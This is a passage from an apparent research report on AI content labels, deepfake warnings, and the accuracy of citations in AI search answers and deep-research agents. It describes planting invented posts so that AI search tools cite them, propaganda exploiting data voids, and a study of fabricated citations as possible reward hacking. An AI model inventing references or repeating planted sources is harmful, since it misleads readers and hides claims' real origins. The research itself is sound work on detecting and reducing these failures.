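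The experiment may understate how useful labels are, because half of the AI images accompanied true claims, so a label gave no information about whether a post was true. The researchers needed this balance to separate the effect of the image's origin from the effect of the claim. They could not find enough real posts that used AI images to make true claims, so they created some by rewriting the captions of misleading posts. On a platform where AI images mostly accompany false claims, doubting labelled posts would be a reasonable shortcut.

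### The implied truth effect

The increased belief in false claims with human-made images is probably an example of the implied truth effect, which researchers first described in experiments with fact-checkers' warnings. When some false stories carry a warning, people find the stories without one more credible because they assume somebody has checked them. This assumption is usually wrong, because fact-checkers examine only a small share of stories. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

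A reader who sees no AI label may conclude that AI did not make the picture, and then that the post is true. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, even when the first is right. The genuine photograph of a girl in Gaza that Grok placed in the wrong country would rightly have no AI label, and AI labels on the posts around it might make the wrong location more convincing.

Another possible explanation, from Höltervennhoff and colleagues, is that labels draw people's attention to the new danger of AI and away from old tricks such as cropping a photograph or giving it a false caption. They also note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover in their study of labelled headlines. The effect may therefore be weaker for text or depend on the experiment.

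This reliance can help or harm, depending on which posts get labels. Suppose, to simplify, that a label lowers people's acceptance of a claim by 5 percentage points and a missing label raises it by 2 points, whether or not the claim is true. The table shows three invented feeds.

| Feed | False claims labelled | True claims labelled | Change in false claims accepted | Change in true claims accepted |
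|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI images spread evenly, all labelled | 50% | 50% | −1.5 points | −1.5 points |
| AI images mostly used to deceive, all labelled | 80% | 10% | −3.6 points | +1.3 points |
| Deceivers avoid labels, honest users don't | 10% | 30% | +1.3 points | −0.1 points |

Supporters of labelling have the second feed in mind, where people's judgement improves. In the third, people suspect honest users, and deceivers benefit from the missing labels. Real platforms are probably closer to the third. Most of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found by searching had no platform label, and false claims illustrated with genuine photographs would get no AI label even if detection were perfect.

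One remedy would be to label authentic material instead. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend exploring this, partly because their participants were more prone to doubt true claims than to believe false ones. They cite YouTube, which shows the notice "Captured with a camera" when a video's Content Credentials support it. Such a notice would help a witness whose genuine video people doubt. But someone could post a genuine video of last year's flood as if it were happening now, and viewers who take the notice as a sign of truth would be easier to fool.

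### Labels on headlines and articles

Labels on text also lower belief in accurate content. Altay and Gilardi tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "False".

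Most such experiments recruit volunteers from online panels, who may use AI more than other people do. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) instead used a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page designed to look like the BBC's website. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated it.

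The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4 per cent of the range, and lowered interest in the policy by about 3 per cent of the range. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on people's general concern about misinformation online. So the label did not cause a wider loss of trust, at least after a single article.

The label seems to lower perceived accuracy partly because people are unfamiliar with AI. Half of the participants first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. Wang and colleagues expected this to strengthen the label's negative effect, but perceived accuracy fell by 0.16 points less among those who had read it. At the time, 53 per cent of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. That share must be much lower now, and the label's effect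 may be smaller too.

People can find a message less credible and still be just as persuaded by it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The message had no label, a label attributing it to an "expert AI model", or a label attributing it to a human policy expert. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

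On average, the messages moved people's views by 9.74 points. This shift differed by about 0.1 points between people who saw the AI label and people who saw no label, and the confidence interval excludes a difference of more than 2 points in either direction. Ratings of the message's accuracy and intentions to share it did not differ significantly either. People had read and accepted the label, since 94.6 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed that AI was the author. Older participants were an exception, as messages labelled as AI-written persuaded them less than messages labelled as human-written.

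This is a strong result, but three features of the experiment limit it. Calling the model an "expert" may have offset some of the distrust that a plain "AI-generated" label would cause. The researchers chose policies that few people have firm opinions about. They also corrected factual errors in the messages by hand, so ignoring the label did not mislead participants.

It is also debatable whether a label should make an argument less persuasive. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if a camera recorded it, but the quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. A reader needs to know who wrote an argument mainly when it rests on facts she can't check. The results for the labelled messages therefore don't show that readers judged badly, only that lawmakers can't rely on labels to limit the influence of AI-written campaigns.

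Other experiments have found that AI labels do reduce persuasion. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes Ji and Zhang's studies of AI-written corrections to false health claims. An "AI-written" label made the corrections less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. The label was harmful here because it weakened corrections of misinformation. An earlier review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which labeling arguments as AI-written made them less persuasive, especially compared with arguments attributed to a human expert. In another experiment it describes, disclosure made little difference to the persuasiveness of messages tailored to the reader's personality.

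### Influence that survives a believed warning

A deepfake can influence people who accept that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants.

In the first, 75 Americans read a warning that they were about to see a deepfake. They then watched a video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, appeared to admit to taking a bribe. Another 100 people saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say. The average was 0.87 among those who heard the fake confession and −0.40 among those who didn't. Of the 75 people warned, 52 accepted that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those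 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it.

The second experiment added real videos and a general warning that deepfakes exist. The table shows average guilt ratings. People who could not hear the confession gave an average rating of −0.29.

| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General: deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific: this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

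The specific warning removed nearly two thirds of the deepfake's effect, far more than AI labels achieved with images or headlines. But it also seemed to weaken the effect of the real confession when the researchers deliberately mislabeled it, so a false label could protect a guilty official. In the third experiment, which used a different video, the corresponding fall was smaller and not statistically significant.

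The general warning is the more worrying of the two because it lowered people's ratings of guilt for both videos without making them more likely to think either was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such warnings because they could make people cynical about all video.

The third experiment used an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that somebody had seen her eating a burger. Of the 30 people who read the warning and accepted that the video was a deepfake, half still concluded from the video that the story was true.

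Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a problem with their scenarios. Carter was a fictional person in a fictional deepfake, and participants had almost no other information about him. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story they were judging, much as a cinema audience accepts that a character is guilty without believing the film is real. The participants' written explanations gave no sign of this confusion, but the researchers can't rule it out.

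Another reason for caution is that the analysis counted people as accepting the warning even if they answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake. Someone who thinks a confession may be fake can consistently think the speaker may be guilty. The results would be more striking if they held among people who were certain the video was a deepfake.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in a far larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which included two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most of them watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. In both experiments, a warning that the video was a deepfake and "likely to be false" reduced ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed well above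 those of people who hadn't seen the video.

The researchers also tried to make the witness less believable. In the first experiment, she spoke with either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research suggested that British listeners would trust a foreign accent less. They trusted it more, possibly because flaws in an AI voice are harder to hear in an unfamiliar accent. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced her as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the damaging introduction together only about halved the video's effect, compared with an unlabelled video of the doctor.

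These scenarios were also fictional, so the objection about stories within stories still applies. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment with real politicians. In 2021, Hameleers and colleagues showed deepfakes of the American politician Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma to some of their more than 3,000 participants. Most viewers found the videos hard to believe, but their opinion of the politicians still fell. A fact-check shown immediately afterwards made the videos even less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage faded on its own by the end of the week.

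Psychologists call this the continued influence effect and have found it in many studies of corrected news stories. One explanation is that people build a mental account of an event and dislike gaps in it. If a warning discredits the witness who named the driver but doesn't establish who was driving, people keep the only answer they have. If this explanation is right, a label that supplied the missing information would work better. For the flood photograph, the label could show the camera's original thumbnail with the van still in it. The deepfake experiments did not test this kind of remedy.

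### Warnings outside the laboratory

Nearly all of these results come from surveys in which people saw few posts and knew researchers wanted their opinion. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning on its own for at least five seconds, which few platforms would do. Wittenberg and colleagues expect smaller effects in a real feed, where labels are easier to miss.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study of misinformation warnings on Twitter, which found that the warnings did not change how people interacted with posts overall, although those that gave context or a good explanation could reduce interaction. The warnings were about false claims, not AI use, but the result agrees with the surveys in which AI labels hardly changed what people intended to do.

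### The cost of disclosing AI use

Disclosing the use of AI can also reduce trust in the people who made the content. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, reports that Schilke and Reimann found this effect in experiments with more than 3,000 participants, whether or not participants already suspected the use of AI. Participants saw work done with AI as less legitimate, so they trusted the people who made it less.

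The loss of trust in AI-written text may be greatest when only some people use AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with profiles of Airbnb hosts. People trusted a profile less for being AI-written only when they thought the set mixed AI-written and human-written profiles. Most places where people read others' writing now contain such a mixture.

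A penalty for disclosure gives honest people a reason to stay silent. Suppose a novelist would lose 10 per cent of her sales by disclosing that AI helped her, and 50 per cent if she kept quiet and was exposed. If the chance of exposure is below one in five, her expected loss is smaller if she stays silent. Detectors miss most light AI editing, so the chance is probably much lower than that for a writer who used AI only to tidy her sentences.

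Evidence from the book trade fits this reasoning. Dibia describes a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and compared the results with Amazon sales records. Some books with substantial detected AI text sold well enough to take top places from other books, and none of these disclosed the use of AI. The study doesn't establish why the writers didn't disclose it, and the detector may have misclassified some of the books.

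Readers form their own suspicions when nobody discloses whether AI was used. Dibia analysed 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4 per cent of the reviews suggested that AI had written the book. The share was 5.7 per cent for gardening books and 35 per cent for books about generative AI, though the generative AI category had only 37 critical reviews. Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as pasted chatbot answers or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for dull writing, so they could be accusing authors who had never used AI.

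These suspicions need not hurt a book much. The book most often accused had an average rating of 4.1 out of 5 stars, even though half of its critical reviews mentioned AI. Dibia selected the reviews that other customers had found most helpful and added extra one-star reviews, so the percentages describe the most visible criticism rather than the opinion of all readers.

Tools that automatically mark content remove some of this temptation, because the novelist doesn't have to decide whether to add a watermark. But she and her publisher usually still decide whether readers see a label. As long as labels reduce trust and omitting them seldom has consequences, the loss of trust also weakens the first claim in the case for disclosure, that people who use AI mark its involvement.

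The British survey and Butler and colleagues' results with Microsoft engineers both suggest that the penalty could fade as AI becomes familiar. That would be good for honest authors but might make labels less useful against deception. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suspect that people doubt labelled claims partly because they dislike AI. If so, people who no longer mind AI would also be less wary of false claims with an AI label.

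## Citations in AI answers: what they must show and how often they fail

An editor can use a citation to check the clause about 1998 if the link works and the page contains the claim, which an AI label doesn't make possible. Tests of citations are therefore relevant to three claims in the case for disclosure, those about marking, survival and better judgement.

### How a retrieval system writes a cited answer

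A retrieval system is an AI system that fetches documents and answers from them. For the flood caption, it would work roughly like this:

1. The model turns the picture desk's request into search queries, such as "river level Tuesday".
2. A search engine returns a list of pages, and software selects the passages that best match the queries.
3. The software adds these passages to the model's input, each with a number that stands for its web address.
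4. The model writes the caption.
5. The model inserts the numbers as it writes, or separate software matches sentences to passages afterwards. The reader sees the numbers as links.

In step 4, the model can draw on its training as well as the passages, and can mix the two in one sentence. That may be why the caption combined Tuesday's river level with a clause about 1998.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, reach more than two billion people and are probably the most widely seen retrieval system. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 Overviews in March and April 2026. The median Overview cited eight sources. Nearly 30 per cent of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search, so Google evidently chooses sources for Overviews differently from how it ranks pages.

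"Deep research" agents repeat the cycle many times and write a long report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that one Google agent gave an average of 113 web addresses per question in a test.

### Four things a citation needs

A good citation has four properties, and each can fail while the other three hold.

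| Property | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|
| The source exists | The chatbot used the water authority's page on Tuesday, but the authority has since deleted it |
| The source supports the sentence | The chatbot took the river level from the authority's page and added the comparison with 1998, which isn't there |
| The model used the source | The chatbot wrote a correct sentence from its training, then attached a good page that happens to agree |
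| The source is reliable | The chatbot accurately repeated a local blog's claim about 1998, but the blogger had made it up |

Citing an invented web address is worse than citing a page that has since been deleted, because there was never a page that the model could have used or that could have supported the sentence.

Readers can check the first two properties by opening the link, and the fourth by finding out who wrote the page. They can't check the third, because the answer doesn't show how the model produced it.

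Even a source that supports the answer can be hard to check. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, notes that citations typically point to broad sources, such as a webpage or an entire paper. A doctor who wants to confirm one dose may have to search thirty pages for it.

### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), an early audit with human judges, measured citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. Precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

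Suppose a chatbot writes a five-sentence summary of the flood with six links:

| Statement | Links | Links that support it | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The river reached 3.1 metres on Tuesday | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Two streets flooded | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The council opened a shelter | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The level was the highest since 1998 | 2 | 0 | No |
| The rain will stop on Thursday | 0 | 0 | No |

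Recall is 3/5, or 60 per cent, and precision is 4/6, or 67 per cent. If the chatbot dropped the two useless links, precision would rise to 100 per cent and recall would stay at 60 per cent. If it cited every page for every sentence, recall might rise, but precision would probably fall sharply. In the 2023 audit, Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, had a precision of 89.5 per cent but a recall of only 58.7 per cent. Most of its links were good, but about four statements in ten lacked full support.

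Neither measure depends on whether a statement is true. The river may well have been at its highest since 1998, but a reader can't confirm that from the links.

### Who decides what counts as support

Checking thousands of statements by hand takes too long, so most recent studies use an AI model as the judge and have people check a sample. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

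Agreement among human judges, and between them and AI judges, varies a lot between studies. Xu and colleagues had two people label 100 claims, and kappa between them was 0.94. The AI judge matched the people's final verdict on 98 claims and was too generous on the other two. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), people had the harder task of choosing among six labels for 50 sentences from deep-research reports. Kappa between people was 0.71, and the AI judge matched their final label 76 per cent of the time.

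An AI judge's errors can also fall mostly in one direction. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used a judge called HallOumi to test AI Overviews on health questions. Its verdicts matched people's on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 mismatches, people thought the source supported the statement but HallOumi labelled it unsupported. Correcting for this raised the study's estimate of the share of supported statements from 47 to 57 per cent, with a confidence interval of 45 to 69 per cent.

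Sources can also support a claim to different degrees. One Overview gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars, but one cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the show's usual length as about three and a half hours. Xu and colleagues classed the claim as vaguely supported and counted it as consistent with its sources, though a stricter judge would have rejected it. This choice matters little in their data, since only 4.4 per cent of claims were vaguely supported.

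### Links that lead nowhere

Rao and colleagues tested whether cited pages exist. When a link didn't open, they searched for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old webpages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't. Across ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 5 to 18 per cent of links did not open, and 3 to 13 per cent appeared never to have existed. The rate of hallucinated links was 10.7 per cent for the two deep-research agents and 4.8 per cent for the eight models with ordinary search.

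The researchers describe their rates of hallucinated links as lower bounds, partly because they left out links that blocked their software. But the archive is incomplete, so a real page that nobody archived would count as hallucinated, which pushes the estimate up. The models are also old now, and newer ones do better. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 94 per cent of links worked for each of eleven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

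AI citations are often faulty in medicine. In a second test by Rao and colleagues, 17.4 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare did not open, compared with 4 per cent of its links on mathematics. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that the chatbot fabricated 7 per cent of the 2,736 references it gave for orthopaedic guidelines. Only 49 per cent of the references were correct in every detail, and 37 per cent had the wrong PMID, the number that identifies a paper in the medical database PubMed. A reader who looks up a wrong number may find a different paper and conclude that the right one doesn't exist.

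### How often the source supports the sentence

A link that opens often leads to a page that doesn't support the sentence. The rates in recent studies range widely:

| Study | What it tested | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in AI Overviews, from trending searches | 89% |
| Oumi, early 2026 | 4,876 claims in AI Overviews, from difficult factual questions | 67% |
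| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175 cited statements in AI Overviews, from health questions | 57% after correction |
| Onweller and colleagues | Citations in research reports by eleven commercial models | 39–77%, depending on the model |

The first three rows concern the same product, but their results differ partly because the judges could use different amounts of text. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the Overview supported it. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) explains that Oumi, an AI company that ran its test for the *New York Times*, used only the fragments of pages that Google's links pointed to. Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against its own citations. Their result is closer to what a reader would find by clicking the link beside a sentence, while the 89 per cent figure reflects what a reader would find by checking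 all eight pages.

The questions also differed. Xu and colleagues found support for 95 per cent of claims on health topics, but only 74 of their Overviews were about health, and those came from popular searches. Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, some of them several hundred words long. One Overview included an instruction for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction.

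Xu and colleagues counted 11 per cent of claims as unsupported, but the true rate may be lower because they could not check cited social media posts. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5 per cent. Of the 11 per cent, 7 percentage points were claims that no checked source mentioned, 2.7 were claims that a cited source contradicted, and the rest were claims on which the sources contradicted one another.

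The study of health questions also found that about 21 per cent of all statements in the Overviews were factual statements with no citation. Counting these as unsupported, and excluding statements the researchers could not check, gives a recall of roughly 40 per cent. Overviews with no citations anywhere were more common for high-risk questions (17.6 per cent) than for low-risk ones (6.4 per cent), though the difference was smaller among short questions.

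A citation that fails to support an answer is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, but it means the reader can't use that source to check it. Agnoli and colleagues graded the Overviews against criteria written by doctors and found no correlation between an answer's score and how well its sources supported it. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. In Oumi's test, 91 per cent of Overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39 per cent were both correct and fully supported.

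### Longer research, weaker support

Citations in deep-research reports often fail to support the facts they are attached to, even though the number of links makes these reports look better sourced than short answers. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, more than 80 per cent of each commercial model's citations led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the specific facts in only 77 per cent of cases for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 39 per cent for the worst, GPT-5 Mini.

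More searching made the citations less reliable. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their facts fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4, and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked, and nearly all were still relevant. The researchers suggest that the models have trouble matching facts to sources when there are many of both.

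The scoring probably exaggerates the problem. It treated each citation separately, so if a sentence combined one fact from the water authority with another from the council, neither page would support the whole sentence and both citations would fail. Longer research may well produce more such sentences, which could explain part of the decline. A link at the end of a passage also counted as a citation for every uncited sentence before it.

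Hirsch and colleagues looked inside three open-source research systems to find out where the errors begin. In such a system, one model summarises pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and a third, the orchestrator, writes the report. The researchers compared each model's output with its own input and sorted the mistakes into four types:

- **Hallucination:** the input doesn't support the sentence.
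- **Uncited input:** the sentence relies on a note that had no source.
- **Uncited output:** the note had a source, but the model left it out.
- **Insufficient citations:** the model kept some of the necessary sources and dropped others.

Models that worked on one document at a time made few mistakes. In the top-ranked system, Nvidia's AI-Q, 4 per cent of the extracts from single pages were faulty, compared with 62 per cent of the summaries of several pages. About 85 per cent of the errors in its final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31 per cent of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Many sentences that look invented to a reader were therefore based on the system's notes, and better record-keeping could fix their citations.

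### What has changed since 2023

The 2023 audit found that, on average across four search engines, 74.5 per cent of citations supported their statements. In 2025, the Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the articles. More than 60 per cent of the answers were wrong (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review). In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an assessment of more than 3,000 AI answers about the news. Of these, 45 per cent had at least one significant problem, 31 per cent had serious problems with sourcing, and 20 per cent had major problems with accuracy (EBU, 2025). Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

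These figures don't form a trend, because finding an article from an excerpt is a different task from supporting a sentence, and the broadcasters counted whole answers instead of single citations. Comparisons within one study are more useful. The BBC's results improved somewhat on those it had published earlier in 2025, but errors were still common. Oumi ran the same 158 questions before and after Google moved AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 89 to 94 per cent, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 per cent.

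Webb notes that Google objected to the question set as unrepresentative and containing errors. That objection mainly affects the accuracy figures and does less to explain why support fell on identical questions, though 158 questions is a small sample. AI search has probably become more accurate since 2023, but there is no good evidence that its citations have become equally dependable.

### Whether the model used the source

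All of these tests compare the answer with the cited page, so they can't show whether the model relied on that page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correct citations, where the document supports the claim, and faithful ones, where the model relied on the document to make the claim. The paper uses the term post-rationalisation for cases where the model writes from its training and then cites a document that agrees. In the paper's experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful.

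The health study fits this explanation. If Gemini wrote its answers mostly from training and added links later, how well the linked sources supported an answer would be unrelated to its accuracy, as the researchers found. But they acknowledge that out-of-date sources could produce the same pattern, and that they would need to compare Gemini's answers with and without retrieval to know which explanation is right.

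A system that copies addresses from real search results will sometimes link to a page that has since disappeared. Such stale links made up about 65 per cent of the dead links from OpenAI's deep-research agent. For four of OpenAI's ordinary search models, none of the dead links had any trace in the archive. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that those models were not copying addresses from their search results, although they couldn't inspect the systems, and each model had produced only about 300 to 400 links.

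An editor who wants to confirm a river level may not care whether the chatbot used the page it cites, as long as the page is reliable and supports the figure. Faithfulness matters more when someone has to trace an error. If the water authority corrects Tuesday's figure, a chatbot that took its answer from the page should change its next answer, but one that relied on training may repeat the old figure and link to a page that now contradicts it. An unfaithful citation also hides the claim's real origin, which provenance disclosure is supposed to reveal.

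### Unreliable and planted sources

A retrieval system can only be as reliable as the pages it selects. Xu and colleagues found that the domains cited in AI Overviews were more credible on average than the first page of ordinary results, while Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited health pages scored slightly lower than the top five results on four of six quality criteria. These findings are compatible because Xu and colleagues also compared Overviews with only the first three results, which people are most likely to read, and found those results slightly more credible than the Overview citations.

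Some of the sources that AI answers cite are also AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on 712 queries. According to a summary in *User First Intelligence* (2026), a detector classed as AI-generated about 16 per cent of the different sources they cited. The detector will have misjudged some pages, and an AI-written page may be accurate. But errors can spread when one AI system cites another's output. If the newspaper publishes the flood caption, another chatbot can cite the newspaper for the claim about 1998, and that citation will be both supported and faithful.

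People can also plant pages for AI search tools to cite. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) tested this with ten harmless invented topics, such as a smart door latch. The researchers published one post about each on YouTube and on the Chinese sites Sohu and CSDN, then asked ten AI search platforms three questions about each topic every day for a week. For one invented concept, 76 of the 210 answers cited the planted posts, and 73 repeated details that the researchers had made up as markers. Results varied by platform, and DeepSeek never cited the posts. The test conditions favored manipulation because no genuine pages about the topics existed to compete with the planted ones.

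Propagandists look for similar gaps in real news coverage. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. The subjects were chosen because they were vulnerable, so that rate does not apply to news questions in general.

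The think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five AI models to study claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned propaganda organisation founded by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or strengthened the organisation's claims, 31 per cent used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52 per cent rebutted them. In one case, a Mistral model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in mining cryptocurrency at state power stations, using the organisation's own material as its source.

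It is debatable whether a visible link to such material exposes the propaganda or makes it respectable. The Global Disinformation Index argues that citing a hostile state's site need not be a problem if the answer names the source clearly and puts its claims in context, because the reader can then investigate. The 31 per cent of answers that hid the origin support this argument, since they gave readers no reason for suspicion. A link to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, would at least warn anyone who recognises the name.

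A bare link tells readers much less when the source's name is unfamiliar or misleading. "Foundation to Battle Injustice" sounds like a human rights group, and a link to a planted video shows YouTube's name rather than the name of whoever made it. *Verifiable by Construction* also warns that readers often treat the presence of a citation as proof. For sources like these, the answer itself needs to identify who is behind the page, because with only a link, readers have to find that out themselves.

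The usual citation tests would not catch the problem either, because the propaganda page exists, it supports the sentence, and the model may well have used it. A chatbot that repeated the story about the power stations accurately, with a link after every sentence, would score 100 per cent on recall and precision.

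## Training models to cite their sources

A developer can reward a citation because the source exists, supports the sentence, was used by the model, or is reliable. Most methods reward only one or two of these properties. Training mainly improves whatever it rewards, so a chatbot trained only to score higher on citation recall and precision would not learn to choose better sources.

Developers mainly use two kinds of training. In fine-tuning, they show the model examples of good answers and adjust it to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers and a program or another model scores each one. Training then makes answers with a high score, or reward, more likely.

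### Learning from people's preferences

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early systems trained with human feedback to cite their sources. People compared answers that came with quoted sources, and the developers trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. They then used its scores to improve the main model's answers. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SelfCite* that collecting human judgements is slow and expensive, especially for long documents.

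Raters who read the cited sources can teach a model to support its claims. But an invented reference looks as good as a real one to raters who don't read them, so a model could learn to produce impressive references instead of real ones. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for evidence in open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. Twelve versions answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine from memory. Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a faulty reference from 34 to 74 per cent among the post-trained versions. A reference was faulty if it did not exist or did not support the claim. The share was 28 percentage points lower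 when the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources than when it asked for citations, so length alone does not explain the rise. Among the versions without post-training, the same request lowered the share from 9 to 1 per cent, but those versions seldom cited anything, so this is poor evidence that they were more careful.

Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on only surface features of the citations, such as their number. It picked the post-trained answers 86 per cent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A hurried human rater might well favour them for the same reason.

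Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven, which seems right. A model trained to follow instructions may invent two papers simply because the user asked for two and it cannot recall any that fit. Settling the question would require an experiment that varies the reward during training. The prompt also makes a large difference. Under a prompt stating that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, 32 per cent of all answers contained a citation, compared with 68 per cent under a neutral prompt. Some of the lost citations were presumably good.

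### Learning from checked examples

Developers can avoid using human raters by having strong AI models write the training examples. LongCite used commercial models to find the passages behind each statement in an answer and pick out the sentences that supported it. It then fine-tuned small open models on about 45,000 such answers.

LongBench-Cite tests how well models cite their sources when answering questions about long documents. GPT-4o judges the citations, and the benchmark combines recall (R) and precision (P) into one score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). An ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model, given one example in its prompt, scored 19.7 out of 100. A Llama model of the same size fine-tuned on the LongCite examples scored 73.8, higher than GPT-4o itself, which scored 65.6. The fine-tuned model's answers were about as correct as those of a similar model trained to answer without citations.

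This is a large improvement in support, but the task is easier than web search because the model cites numbered sentences in a document it has been given. It has little opportunity to invent a source and doesn't need to judge which sites are reliable.

### Taking the cited passage away

Chuang and colleagues designed a citation reward that requires no human labels and no second model as judge. The reward depends on how likely the model is to write the same sentence without the cited passage, and how likely it is to do so with only that passage.

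Suppose a chatbot has read several pages about the flood and written that the river reached 3.1 metres on Tuesday. The table uses invented probabilities to compare two possible citations. Real sentences have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.

| Cited passage | Probability with all pages | Without the cited passage | With only the cited passage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
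| The water authority's river level | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.25 | ln(0.25 / 0.01) = 3.2 |
| The council's notice about a shelter | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.008 | ln(0.008 / 0.19) = −3.2 |

Taking away the water authority's passage makes the sentence 20 times less likely, so the passage was necessary. On its own, the passage makes the sentence slightly more likely than all the pages together do, so it was also sufficient. The reward adds these two effects:

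Reward = [ln p(all) − ln p(without)] + [ln p(only) − ln p(all)] = ln p(only) − ln p(without)

For each statement in an answer, the researchers had the LongCite model propose ten citations and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. They then trained the model on 2,000 questions to prefer answers with the improved citations over answers with its original ones, which raised F1 to 77.9 without choosing among ten citations. Combining the two methods raised it to 79.1. Training hardly changed the correctness of the answers (69.6 before, 69.8 after).

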